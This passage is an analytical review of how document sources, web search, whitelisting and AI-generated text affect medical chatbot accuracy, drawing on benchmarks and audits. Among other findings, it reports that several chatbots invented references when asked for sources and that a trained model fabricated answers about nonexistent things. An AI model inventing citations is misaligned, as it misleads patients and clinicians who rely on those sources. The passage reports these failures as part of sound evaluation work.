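GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 without any documents, and adding them slightly lowered its scores on the exam sets. With the combined corpus it went from 89.4% to 87.2% on MMLU-Med, from 84.0% to 82.8% on MedQA, and from 69.9% to 66.7% on MedMCQA. The first two drops could be noise, but the MedMCQA drop amounts to about 135 questions and is well outside the sampling error. The same corpus raised its score from 39.6% to 70.6% on PubMedQA and from 84.3% to 92.6% on BioASQ. Its overall average therefore rose by 6.5 points, which hides the drops on the exam sets.

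A likely reason is that a passage helps when it contains information the model lacks and otherwise distracts it. GPT-3.5, which had more gaps in its knowledge, gained between one and a half and three points on each exam set from the same combined corpus. The number of passages matters too. Eight or fewer often contained too little useful material for the exam questions, and could even keep GPT-3.5 from using its existing knowledge. Its accuracy generally rose as the number of passages increased to 32.

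The search method mattered about as much as the choice of collection. GPT-3.5's average with PubMed ranged from 64.4% to 70.3% depending on how it was searched. SPECTER, an encoder trained to compare articles with each other rather than with questions, gave the lowest average, and merging BM25 with MedCPT gave the highest. That spread of about six points is more than twice the gap between StatPearls and Wikipedia in the table, so a poor search can easily hide a difference between two sources or create one.

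### MedWiki against textbooks

Most of Wikipedia has nothing to do with medicine, so a medical subset might do better than the whole. Liévin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Open-Domain Question Answering*, built one called MedWiki by searching Wikipedia for every answer option in MedQA and MedMCQA and keeping the top ten articles for each. MedWiki has 293,600 articles, about 4.5% of English Wikipedia. Some are not medical, because the search matched words rather than subjects.

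Two small language models then answered the US exam questions using passages from either MedWiki or the MedQA textbooks. BioBERT scored 40.46% with MedWiki and 39.54% with the textbooks, while BioLinkBERT scored 42.25% and 41.05%. On 1,273 questions, those gaps come to about 12 and 15 questions. Both models scored well below the pass mark of about 60% with either source.

Liévin and colleagues thought that Wikipedia's style helped. Its articles are concise and put the most important facts at the top, and each passage includes its article's title, which gives the model the passage's topic. Software had converted the textbooks from printed pages to text, leaving parts unreadable. MedWiki also had about eight times as many words as the textbooks.

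MedWiki also had an unfair advantage. The team built it by searching Wikipedia for the answer options of every question, including the test questions. They searched for wrong options as well as right ones, so the corpus doesn't reveal which answers are correct, but it does contain the articles that Wikipedia's search returned for each disease, drug or mechanism in the test. A corpus for patients' future questions can't be built this way, because those questions aren't known in advance.

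*To Generate or to Retrieve?* (Frisoni, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies passages that a model writes itself, but it also repeats the comparison with larger models. This time textbooks did slightly better than MedWiki. On MedQA, Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters, scored 51.4% with textbooks, 50.4% with MedWiki and 49.6% with no documents. Llama 2, at the same size, scored 37.9%, 37.2% and 37.2%. Neither source helped much on MedQA, and the two studies together favor neither source overall. MedWiki helped Zephyr more on other tests, adding about six points on the medical part of MMLU and about four on MedMCQA.

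The tie is unexpected given the usual argument for textbooks. *Augmenting Black-box LLMs with Medical Textbooks for Biomedical Question Answering* (2023) argues that textbooks offer richer and more specialised knowledge than Wikipedia and more reliable information than a search engine. They are also compact. The study's 51 licensing-exam textbooks total just over 27 million tokens, while Wikipedia has billions. All of this may be true, and textbooks may well be the safer source for a clinician, but the difference has little effect on exam scores.

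The exam questions help to explain this. One MedQA question describes a 65-year-old man who is receiving external beam radiation for anal cancer and asks how radiation affects cancer cells. The correct option is that it breaks double-stranded DNA. A textbook or an encyclopedia article on radiotherapy is likely to state this. A PubMed search with the same words is more likely to return trials that compare treatments for anal cancer, which don't need to explain the mechanism.

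Frisoni and colleagues similarly argue that exam questions call for broad general knowledge, and that extracts from specialised papers often don't apply to them and can add noise. They point out that three small models with access to PubMed scored between 39% and 43% on MedMCQA, while the system Liévin's team built on MedWiki reached 58.3%. This comparison is loose, because Liévin's team had also trained the search part of their system on exam questions. With ordinary BM25 search, their model scored 51.6%. That still favours Wikipedia, though the models differed too.

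### MedOmniKB, 2025

Every model tested in MIRAGE is now obsolete. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions date from mid-2023, and the open models, such as Llama 2, are of a similar age. Their exact scores therefore don't show what a current system can do. The pattern might still hold, with PubMed helping on research questions and no single source helping much on exams. Two later comparisons provide evidence on this.

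Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Omni-RAG*, built a larger library named MedOmniKB, with five kinds of source:

- 27,700 books and similar references, including StatPearls and the 18 textbooks;
- 45,700 guideline documents from 13 guideline sources;
- 25.3 million PubMed titles and abstracts;
- 6.4 million Wikipedia articles;
- a graph, meaning a database of 1.7 million medical concepts and the relations between them, built from a standard medical vocabulary and a drug database.

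The researchers trained a small model to write a separate search query for each source, and a second small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions using the retrieved documents. They then deleted the documents from one source at a time and measured the loss in accuracy. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on MedQA, PubMedQA and SEER, a set of treatment-planning questions.

| Documents available | MedQA | PubMedQA | SEER |
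|---|---|---|---|
| All five sources | 77.0 | 60.2 | 61.9 |
| No books | 70.4 | 52.6 | 56.8 |
| No guidelines | 72.4 | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| No research abstracts | 71.7 | 35.4 | 51.2 |
| No Wikipedia | 72.4 | 58.2 | 55.5 |
| No graph | 71.5 | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| None | 60.8 | 34.6 | 51.0 |

The PubMedQA column confirms the MIRAGE finding that accuracy is higher when a model can use the corpus the questions came from. Without the research abstracts, accuracy falls to 35.4%, almost the same as with no documents.

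The MedQA results fit MIRAGE less well. Each single source made little difference there, but here removing any one lowers the score by four to seven points, with books having the largest effect. Wikipedia and guidelines matter equally. On treatment planning, guidelines add almost ten points, which makes sense because they exist to recommend treatments. This usefully corrects the 2024 advice, which could not have covered guidelines because MedRAG had none.

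These losses do not show how much each source contributes on its own. On MedQA they add up to about 27 points, although all five sources together gained only 16. On SEER, removing either the abstracts or the guidelines leaves the other four sources with almost no benefit. The sources may work together, for instance when an abstract supports a guideline, or the queries may do badly when a source is missing because they were written for a system with all five. A separate test, which gave the trained query writer only one source, gives a better idea of each source's value alone. Books alone raised the MedQA score from 60.8% to 69.2%, abstracts raised PubMedQA from 34.6% to 58.2%, and guidelines raised SEER from 51.0% to 56.8%.

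More importantly, the scores depended on the queries, even when the library stayed the same. When Chen's team searched with the original question, as Xiong's team had done, Qwen's MedQA score rose only from 60.8% to 62.5%, but with the trained queries it reached 77.0%. Llama 3.1, another small model, fell from 66.0% to 60.6% with the original question but reached 77.5% with the trained queries. Perhaps the exam results in MIRAGE were flat because searches that used the whole case history as the query failed to find answers that were in the textbooks and encyclopedias.

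However, the model that wrote the queries had trained on thousands of questions from the same datasets, including 6,000 from MedQA. In training, a larger model marked a query as good if the documents it found supported the correct answer. The trained queries still beat untrained ones when the team left out training questions of the type they were testing, so their advantage does not come only from familiarity with one exam. But a patient's question would be further from the training data, and the gain on it is unknown.

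### MRAG, 2026

*MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) presents a broader benchmark, with 14,816 test samples from 13 datasets in English and Chinese. Its corpus combines medical text from PubMed with general text from Wikipedia, and Li and Zhu also tried live web search. They compared the sources using GPT-3.5, which Xiong's team had already tested.

On PubMedQA, GPT-3.5 scored 36.7% without documents, 68.5% with the medical corpus (PubMed), 57.4% with the general one (an encyclopedia) and 60.2% with the web. The research literature was again clearly the best source for research questions. The order was the same on DRKG, a set of 1,500 questions about how a drug relates to a disease, with 35.5% for the medical corpus, 33.8% for the web and 31.9% for the general corpus. Adding the encyclopedia to PubMed made practically no difference to any of these results.

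Wikipedia's large benefit on PubMedQA is odd because Wikipedia does not contain the abstracts and had lowered the score in MIRAGE. Li and Zhu used 8 passages instead of 32, a different encoder, and a prompt that made the model review and correct its first answer. These differences could explain the conflicting results, but it is unclear which of them mattered.

Li and Zhu's results differ most from the 2024 results on MedQA. The medical corpus raised GPT-3.5's score from 61.5% to 67.0%, the web to 66.3% and the general corpus to 63.6%. In MIRAGE, neither PubMed nor Wikipedia changed the MedQA score by more than half a point. Part of the difference comes from the starting scores, because GPT-3.5 without documents scored 65.0% in MIRAGE and 61.5% here. But its score with PubMed is also about two points higher in the newer study, so calling PubMed useless for exam questions seems too strong.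 Its usefulness probably depends on the search and the prompt.

The results for GPT-4o, a stronger model, are closer to a retest of GPT-4's losses. With the combined corpus, its accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.5% on MMLU-Med and from 76.2% to 75.8% on MedMCQA, both within the variation between runs. On MedQA it rose from 86.5% to 89.3%. So the losses seen with GPT-4 in 2024 had mostly disappeared, but GPT-4o also had much less room to improve. On PubMedQA, the documents still raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 78.3%.

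Not all of MRAG counts as independent evidence. It reports that PMC-LLaMA, an older medical model, scored 52.5, 42.6 and 48.3 with retrieval on the three exam sets and 65.2 on BioASQ. These match the figures Xiong and colleagues published to the decimal place, even though the two studies used different encoders and different numbers of passages, so the scores were probably carried over from the earlier work. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o results differ from anything in MIRAGE and seem to be new.

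These comparisons all used older models than the ones Oermann's team tested against OpenEvidence. For exam questions, the choice of corpus probably matters less now than it did for GPT-3.5, since GPT-4o could already answer most of them unaided. The evidence for using a research corpus is stronger because its advantage held up across all three studies, though only on questions written from the research literature.

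## Answers drawn from live web search

A fixed corpus contains only what its developer loads into it, so a system like MedRAG can't cite a drug label published yesterday. A chatbot with web search can, but its search also reaches clinics' sales pages and blogs that no editor has checked. Many people get answers this way. The medical journal editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice.

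### From question to cited page

Many chatbots can answer either from their weights or by searching the web, depending on the product, its settings and the wording of the question. In August 2025, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy asked nine chatbots six patient questions about surgery, such as "What are the risks of gallbladder removal?" (*Trust, truth and transparency*, 2026). They asked each question once as written and once with a request for references. ChatGPT-5, Grok 3 and two versions of DeepSeek gave no references unless asked.

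When asked, those four chatbots also gave some references that were invented or irrelevant: 2% for ChatGPT-5, 10% and 25% for the DeepSeek versions, and 34% for Grok 3. Some of the fakes had plausible titles and web addresses from real institutions such as the Mayo Clinic. The other five chatbots, which usually cited sources without being asked, invented none. This is likely because the five were searching the web and the four were sometimes writing references from their weights, though Sidhu and colleagues did not record which chatbots ran a search.

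If the chatbot does search, the model usually rewrites the question first. A patient might type "found yesterday's blood thinner still in the box, take it now?", and the model might turn this into "warfarin missed dose next day". Chen's team, using a fixed library, got most of their gain on exam questions by improving the queries alone. The wording of the query can also determine which advice the patient gets. A query that includes "NHS" will probably find the page that tells the patient to skip yesterday's tablet, while one that includes "Mayo Clinic" may find the leaflet that seems to allow taking it.

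A search engine then returns a list of pages, ranked by factors such as matching words, links from other sites and how recent the pages are. None of these measures whether the medical content is right. The software opens some of the pages and pastes their text into the model's input. The context window, the most text a model can process at once, limits how many pages fit. Perplexity, a company that sells a search chatbot, gave Sonar-Pro a window of 200,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for the basic Sonar, so that it could use more sources.

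Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations, which are much easier to check in some products than in others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash put clickable citations in the text. Hovering over one highlighted the passage it belonged to, and clicking it opened the relevant part of the web page. The DeepSeek versions usually listed their references at the end, often without working links, so a reader could not tell which reference was meant to support which statement.

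### The neurology whitelisting study

The most direct test of whether restricting the search helps comes from neurology. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck and colleagues (2025) used 130 questions they wrote from American Academy of Neurology (AAN) guidelines. Half the questions asked for facts, and the other half described a patient and required applying several recommendations to the case.

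The researchers tested three versions of Perplexity on 18 March 2025. Sonar and Sonar-Pro both ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro ran on DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each version answered every question four times with the open web and four times with search restricted to aan.com and neurology.org, the sites of the AAN and its journals. The prompts were identical, so this restriction was the only planned difference between the two conditions. The researchers also tested OpenEvidence on the same questions.

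Two neurologists scored each answer as correct (2), inaccurate (1) or wrong (0) without knowing which system had produced it, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed closely (kappa 0.86). They counted an answer as correct if its recommendation was right, even if the reasoning contained small errors.

| System | Correct, open web | Correct, two sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 314 of 520 (60.4%) | 406 of 520 (78.1%) |
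| Sonar-Pro | 415 of 520 (79.8%) | 456 of 520 (87.7%) |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 422 of 520 (81.2%) | 463 of 520 (89.0%) |

Each question was asked four times, so Sonar's 92 extra correct answers amount to about 23 questions, and the 41 gained by each of the other two versions amount to about ten. The whitelist cut Sonar's wrong answers by a third; without it, Sonar was wrong about one time in eight. It hardly changed the number of wrong answers from the two stronger versions, whose gains came almost entirely from partly right answers becoming fully right, for instance by including a detail that had been missing. The average improvement on the 0-to-2 scale was 0.23 for Sonar and 0.08 for each of the others, and for Sonar-Pro the confidence interval only just excluded zero (0.01 to 0.16).

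OpenEvidence got 429 of 520 answers right, or 82.5%. The team asked each question four times and got the same text each time, probably because OpenEvidence had stored its first answer, so the score effectively rests on 130 answers. Identical answers graded consistently would give a total divisible by four, which 429 is not, so either a few answers did differ or the graders sometimes scored the same text differently. The whitelisted versions of Sonar-Pro and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro scored higher, but the differences were not statistically significant.

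The same system could also answer a question well once and badly the next time. With Sonar on the open web, the rating changed between repeats for 39 of 120 questions, and with Sonar-Pro on the whitelist it changed for 16 of 120. Masanneck and colleagues credit whitelisting with halving this variation, but Sonar-Pro is also the stronger version of Perplexity, which may explain part of the drop.

All the Perplexity versions did better on factual questions than on patient cases, with or without the whitelist. Their odds of a higher rating were about two to four times as high on factual questions. Restricting the search therefore didn't remove the difficulty of applying a guideline to a particular patient. OpenEvidence showed a smaller gap, which could be due to chance.

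The team also classified the pages each answer cited, counting journals, official guidelines and professional societies as professional sources, and news sites, blogs and general health portals as nonprofessional. When Sonar cited at least one nonprofessional page, the odds of a higher rating were half as high (odds ratio 0.50). Halving the odds would lower a 60% chance of being correct to about 43%. When Sonar cited a page from the AAN or its journals, the odds of a higher rating were roughly double (2.18). Sonar-Pro also did better when it cited such pages, but for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro neither kind of citation made a significant difference.

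These odds ratios are weaker evidence than the comparison in the table, because no one controlled which sources the model cited. If a question covers a rare complication that few guidelines discuss, the search is more likely to return a blog and the model is more likely to get the answer wrong, even if the blog did no harm. The whitelist comparison avoids this problem because every question went through both conditions.

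### An answer key on the whitelist

The questions and the graders' standard of a correct answer both came from guidelines published by the whitelisted sites. Whitelisting removed blogs and nearly every other source except those that defined the correct answers. The design therefore resembles PubMedQA in the MIRAGE experiment, where a system that searched PubMed could find the abstract from which the question had been written.

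Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this but give three reasons to think it doesn't explain the whole gain. They had paraphrased some of the questions, no system came close to a perfect score, and OpenEvidence, which searches a much wider literature, did about as well. They take the last result to suggest that authoritative sources matter more than the particular site.

The first two are reasonable, especially since half of the questions could not be answered by finding one sentence. The third is weaker than it looks, because OpenEvidence's 82.5% is close to what Sonar-Pro and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro scored on the open web (79.8% and 81.2%) and noticeably below their scores on the two sites. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the gain came from searching the right site, but it doesn't prove that, because OpenEvidence runs on an undisclosed model and may differ in many other ways.

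A better test, which the team suggests, would ask the same AAN questions but restrict the search to European neurology guidelines. If the gain persisted, it would come from professional sources in general. If it disappeared, the original result would mostly show the benefit of knowing in advance where the answer is.

A neurology department that follows AAN guidelines and wants a chatbot to follow them too has good reason to restrict the chatbot's search to a whitelist, which takes only a setting and doesn't require building a corpus. It couldn't conclude, though, that a whitelist makes answers more accurate in fields without a dominant guideline.

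Reputable sources can disagree. The NHS, the Mayo Clinic and two hospitals, for example, give different advice on missed warfarin tablets, so the choice of sites for a whitelist determines which advice a patient gets. National differences also affect grading. In the neurology study, a chatbot that accurately reported a European recommendation could have lost marks if the American one differed.

The study also didn't test questions that the whitelisted sites couldn't answer, since it took all its questions from AAN guidance. Patients will ask such questions, and a system restricted to two neurology sites would have to report that it found nothing, fall back on the model's weights, or answer from the nearest page it could find. To address this, Masanneck and colleagues propose first having another model pick the approved sites for each question. If that model chose wrongly, the search would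 go to the wrong guideline library, and the reader might not notice because the citations would all be to professional sites.

The systems are old too. The stronger versions gained less than half as much as Sonar, so a current model might gain even less, but the study doesn't show how much. Perplexity may also have changed its search since then, possibly without announcing it.

### Which pages chatbots cite when nobody restricts them

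Most people who ask a chatbot about their health haven't limited it to a list of approved sources. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, recorded what ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited for everyday health questions. They drew 100 questions at random from a Google collection of 3,173, which came from a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. On 11 January 2026, one researcher entered each question in a fresh chat with a request for sources with links, which produced 615 usable citations.

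| Type of organisation | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Hospitals and other medical institutions | 30.6% |
| Government | 19.3% |
| Commercial health information | 12.4% |
| Private practices and small clinics | 11.9% |
| Encyclopedias (Wikipedia) | 10.7% |
| Professional associations | 8.6% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 5.7% |
| News and media | 0.8% |

Established institutions supplied over 75% of the citations, under a generous definition that includes Wikipedia and news outlets. Without them, the share is about 64%. Wikipedia was the most cited source, with 66 citations, followed by the Mayo Clinic with 61 and the Cleveland Clinic with 60. Ten organisations accounted for more than half of all citations.

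For ordinary questions, ChatGPT mostly cited pages that a careful person might have chosen. Only about one citation in eighteen was to a peer-reviewed journal, which is reasonable because questions such as why an eyelid twitches don't need a trial to answer. The commercial sites were mainly familiar ones like Healthline and WebMD, but there were also single citations to the makers of Vicks, Benadryl, Tylenol and Listerine.

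Private practices received 73 citations, spread over 69 organisations, mostly dentists, eye doctors, skin clinics and orthopaedic surgeons. Many have little presence on the web. One children's eye clinic scored 5 out of 100 for domain authority, a search-marketing firm's estimate of how well a site can rank in search results, compared with a median of 89 for the cited sites. A dentist's page on tooth pain may be sound, but no outside editor has checked it, and the dentist benefits if the reader books an appointment.

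Jacques and colleagues also looked for the features that people are taught to check on a health page. About 65% of the cited pages named no author, and 70% mentioned no medical review. About 41% were dated before 2020 or had no date. Commercial health sites mentioned medical review far more often (71%) than government pages (13%) or journals (11%), even though journals normally use peer review. Credibility checklists, which score pages on visible features, could therefore rank Healthline above a government agency.

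Practice websites had the most recent dates, with 62% from 2024 or later. The researchers cite other work in which language models ranked newer documents higher. If ChatGPT's search does the same, a clinic could raise its chances of being cited by putting a new date on an old page. Marketing firms already sell advice on getting into AI answers, under names such as "answer engine optimization". The researchers intended their figures as a baseline from before this became widespread.

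The audit doesn't show whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate or whether the pages supported them. It also covered only one product on one day, and every question included a request for links. Those requests may have changed which pages ChatGPT cited, although evidence from surgery suggests the effect is usually small. When Sidhu and colleagues asked for references, six of the nine chatbots gave significantly more, but only one, Perplexity Research, gave significantly better ones.

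In the surgical study, the quality of references also varied widely between products. Three clinicians rated the 1,249 references from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and they agreed closely. ChatGPT-5's references averaged 2.39, the lowest of all. Over half came from health portals, news sites and blogs, and the model cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. ChatGPT-5 Think, a version of the same model that spends longer on a question and can be selected in the same app, averaged 4.49, and almost half of its references were journal articles.

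These ratings partly reflect the type of source. The clinicians rated journal articles highly, but a hospital leaflet may be more useful to a patient who asks how long it takes to recover from a hernia repair. The sources also varied by topic. The question about weight-loss surgery drew more references from health portals than the two cancer questions did, perhaps because there is more commercial writing about that surgery online.

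### Private clinics as sources for stem cell questions

If commercial writing shapes what a search finds, it should matter most where companies sell unproven treatments. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada tested this with stem cells, as SFU News's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports. They asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" and similar ones about autism and cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto and collected 5,025 links.

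For-profit businesses that sell treatments supplied 23.4% of the links, or nearly 1,200. Research institutions supplied 49.1%, news media 11.9%, community organisations 9.7%, and government and other public bodies 3.7%. The share from for-profit providers ranged from 53% for Meta's Llama to 0.8% for Grok, with Gemini at 28%, ChatGPT at 24%, DeepSeek at 8% and Claude at 4%.

ChatGPT's figure is about twice the share of private practices that Jacques and colleagues found in its citations for everyday questions. The two teams sorted websites differently, so the comparison is rough, but the direction makes sense. A page about eyelid twitching makes little money, whereas a clinic that sells stem cell injections has a financial incentive to publish pages that match what worried families search for. Jeremy Snyder, the lead author, notes that less scrupulous companies often focus on conditions that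 affect children. An audit of everyday questions can therefore make a chatbot's sources look safer than they are for the people most likely to be exploited.

About 17% of the for-profit links led to clinics that don't offer stem cells. They sell applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy with mixed evidence, though none of the questions mentioned it. The researchers think these clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches.

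Chatbots may have inherited some of this from search engines. *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far* (2024), a post on a stem cell blog, complained that Google's ordinary search had for years treated unproven for-profit clinics as the experts. But the search engine alone would not easily explain why the share ranged from 0.8% to 53%. The companies presumably use different search engines and filter results differently, and at least some have found a way to keep most of the clinics out.

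Counting links doesn't show what the answers told people, because a chatbot can cite a clinic and still say clearly that the clinic's treatment is unproven. Snyder worries that users take the text as fact because it comes with "a little link to a supporting source that appears reputable". Many of the businesses his team observed made unsupported claims about treating the three conditions, so a patient who follows the link may read a sales pitch that the chatbot appears to endorse.

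A whitelist is easier to justify here than in neurology because excluding businesses that sell the treatment in question doesn't require anyone to decide which of several guidelines is right. This would also exclude some honest clinics, but a patient who wants to know whether stem cells help with autism loses little by not reading their websites.

### How companies now steer health searches

OpenAI has partly adopted whitelisting, at least for professionals. In April 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free for verified US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, a spokesperson described a "constrained web search of trusted sources", including the Food and Drug Administration and major medical societies, and said the company uses only medical sources for healthcare citations. The American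 Hospital Association was given as an example of a professional medical society, but it represents hospitals, so this may have been a slip for the American Heart Association.

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* says that ChatGPT automatically chooses which sources to use for each prompt, and that citations include the title, journal, authors and date. With the neurology whitelist, the user makes that choice. ChatGPT's approach is close to the two-step design that Masanneck and colleagues proposed, and it has the same weakness if the first step picks poor sources. A clinician can check the pages the system cited but not the ones it passed over.

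OpenAI reported that physicians tested ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations before its launch and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. For a subset of 355 examples, three physicians each specified the citations an answer should have, and the product cited them more often than human physicians did. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.4 did better inside the product than on its own, on a benchmark the company built. This result comes closest to testing the effect of steering the search toward trusted sources, but the product may add more to the model than a restricted search. A comparison like the neurology one, with the same model searching first the whole web and then only the trusted sources, would show how much the restriction contributes.

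OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to hospitals and other organisations. Pennic (2026) reports in *HLTH26* that on 16 November 2026 OpenAI upgraded the product's clinical search and added more than 20 plugins, including UpToDate Expert AI. A hospital that uses this plugin can get answers from a physician-edited reference without leaving a general chatbot.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that US users could connect their medical records and Apple Health data. This could make answers more relevant, for example if the record shows that the patient takes warfarin, but it does not by itself keep a stem cell clinic's website out of the search results.

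In November 2026 WebMD Ignite, a marketing business owned by WebMD, began offering ChatGPT advertising to eligible US health systems in collaboration with OpenAI, according to *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026). Buying an advertisement need not affect which pages the search returns, but a patient asking about a knee replacement may see one hospital's advertisement in the same conversation as a citation to another hospital's website, and will need to tell the two apart.

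## Answers drawn from text written by AI

A medical AI can draw on synthetic text as notes written for a single question, as training data or as web pages, and the effect on reliability differs greatly among the three.

### Passages written for a single question

A system can have one model write passages for another instead of searching for them. Frisoni and colleagues, who also compared textbooks with MedWiki, tested this in 2024 with a system called MedGENIE. They generated the passages with PMC-LLaMA, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on 4.8 million academic papers and 30,000 medical books, and then on medical questions with answers.

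MedGENIE handles an exam question in five steps:

1. The writer model receives two worked examples that a healthcare professional had prepared, then the question with its answer options. It writes three passages, which tend to discuss the options.
2. It receives the question without the options and writes two more passages of general background.
3. Software deletes any phrase in which the writer guesses the answer.
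4. Software puts all five passages, about 200 words each, in front of the question. The three that cover the options come first, because they are more likely to contain the answer.
5. A second model, the reader, picks an option.

Suppose the question is which drug reverses warfarin, and the options include vitamin K and protamine. The first three passages might explain what each drug does (protamine reverses heparin, a different blood thinner), and the other two might explain how warfarin works.

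The table gives the accuracy of four readers, in percent, without any passages and with the generated ones.

| Reader | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU, medical part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36.9 → 52.6 | 35.0 → 44.8 | 49.3 → 58.8 |
| Zephyr | 49.3 → 59.7 | 43.4 → 51.0 | 60.7 → 66.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 55.1 → 64.7 | 53.5 → 54.1 | 70.3 → 70.8 |
| Llama 3 | 60.6 → 63.1 | 55.7 → 56.2 | 69.8 → 68.9 |

Llama 2 gained almost 16 points on MedQA, but Llama 3 gained only 0.7 points on average across the three tests. As with retrieved passages, the models with the least knowledge gained the most. All four models that answered the questions are now old, and a current model would gain even less from text written by a 13-billion-parameter model. The large gains are best treated as specific to small models in 2024.

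These figures may overstate the benefit of generated text, because PMC-LLaMA, which wrote the passages, had been trained on the training questions of both MedQA and MedMCQA. These were not the test questions, so it couldn't simply repeat the answers, but they came from the same exams. MMLU is a fairer test because it has no training questions. Llama 2 still gained 9.5 points there, so training on the exams cannot explain the whole gain. Zephyr, however, scored 66.1% on MMLU with generated passages and 66.9% with passages from MedWiki, so the advantage of generated text over an encyclopedia disappeared on the one test that PMC-LLaMA had not been trained for.

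Frisoni and colleagues also mixed generated passages into the 4.5 million in MedWiki and let the models search the mixture. Llama 2 gained up to 6.4 points on MedMCQA, but that mixture contained passages that PMC-LLaMA had written for the test questions. The generated passages helped little on MMLU, whose questions they were not written for. The best gain there was 1.5 points, and Mistral, another open model, lost slightly.

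A reranker, a model that re-sorts search results by their relevance to the question, ranked the generated text much higher than these results justify. For each question, the team gave it five generated passages and ten from MedWiki. Random ordering would have put a generated passage first a third of the time, but the reranker did so for 91% of MedQA questions, 98% of MedMCQA questions and 96% of MMLU questions. Three of the five generated passages had an advantage, since they were written with access to the answer options, while the MedWiki search used only the question. But the main problem is that a reranker scores relevance, and a passage generated for a question will nearly always be relevant to it, whether or not it is true. A search that covers both checked and generated text could therefore rank the generated text above the checked text.

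The team tried to address this by having GPT-4 Turbo judge the passages. It judged that, on 150 MedQA questions that Zephyr had answered correctly with either set of passages, the generated ones supported the correct answer more often (93.4% against 76.2%). On 50 questions that Zephyr had got wrong with both sets, the figures were 59.2% and 32.0%, so in more than half of these cases the generated text supported the right answer but Zephyr chose another. The scores don't measure whether the rest of each passage was correct. No doctor read the passages, because the team lacked the resources.

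The bigger problem for patients and clinicians is that the generated passages cite no sources, so nobody can check where a claim came from. A retrieved page on missed warfarin doses at least names the hospital whose rule it gives, whereas a generated passage could blend the six-hour, twelve-hour and midnight rules into something that no hospital recommends. Frisoni and colleagues also acknowledge that the model lacks anything published after its training and that it produces a passage for every question, even on topics it has no information about.

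When AI writes an answer on demand, a patient's doctor may have no record of it to examine. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide, developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning, and went to hospital. His physicians could not retrieve the conversation and never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

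### Training data that a model wrote

A training example written by AI can affect every later answer because it changes the model's weights, whereas a generated passage read while answering a question affects only that answer. Developers now train models on very large numbers of generated examples. *MedPsy* (2026) describes small medical models, meant to run on a user's own device, whose training corpus contains about ten million synthetic entries. Some of the questions came from public medical question sets, and a model wrote the others. A much larger model, with 235 billion weights, wrote the reasoning and answers that the small models learned to reproduce. Training one model on another's output in this way is called distillation.

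Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested whether a small model could write useful training data without a large teacher model. They used Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, and gave it headings and their official definitions from the medical subject headings that the National Library of Medicine uses to index PubMed. For each heading, the model wrote a multiple-choice question, reasoning and an answer. Other questions combined headings, such as aspirin and chronic pain. If a new question introduced a further concept, such as gastric ulcer, that concept became a starting point for the next round. From 1,000 seed questions, the team produced 10,000 and trained a fresh copy of the model on them.

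They then compared this with training on the original exam sets, which were compiled by people and contain up to about 200,000 questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Trained on the original exam set | Trained on synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 57.4 | 65.3 |
| MedQA | 56.8 | 68.2 |
| PubMedQA | 50.6 | 82.0 |

Training on the synthetic questions gave scores between 8 and 31 points higher than training on the exam sets, but the two kinds of data differ in more than whether a human or a machine wrote them. The exam sets mostly give only the correct answer, while every synthetic question comes with an explanation. Li's team think this is a likely reason for the gap, and another result in the same experiments supports them. The same model scored 76.2% on MedQA when trained on m23k, a public dataset with long explanations written by a reasoning model, compared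 with 70.1% when trained on the team's own data in the main comparison. The experiments didn't test explanations written by doctors, which would be the proper comparison but an expensive one.

The method used to write the training text mattered about as much as anything else. Li and colleagues used the same small model to write the text, but average scores across five tests ranged from 46.3% to 68.1%, depending on the recipe. The worst results came from recipes that turned reference text into simple questions and answers, which stayed close to their source but taught the model little about reasoning through an exam question. Despite its better score, the model trained with *SAGE* gave made-up answers to 89% of a set of questions about things that don't exist, compared with 91% and 92% for models trained with two rival recipes.

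#### How an error gets from one model to the next

A model learns a wrong statement in the same way as a right one. CoT-Self-Instruct, one of the rival methods in Li's study, produced a question about which nerve fibres were involved in a man's sharp, localised hand pain. The correct answer, A-delta fibres, was not among the options. The generated answer was C fibres, on the grounds that they carry slow, dull, aching pain and that this was consistent with the man's sharp pain. A student model trained on this example learns both the wrong answer and the faulty reasoning behind it.

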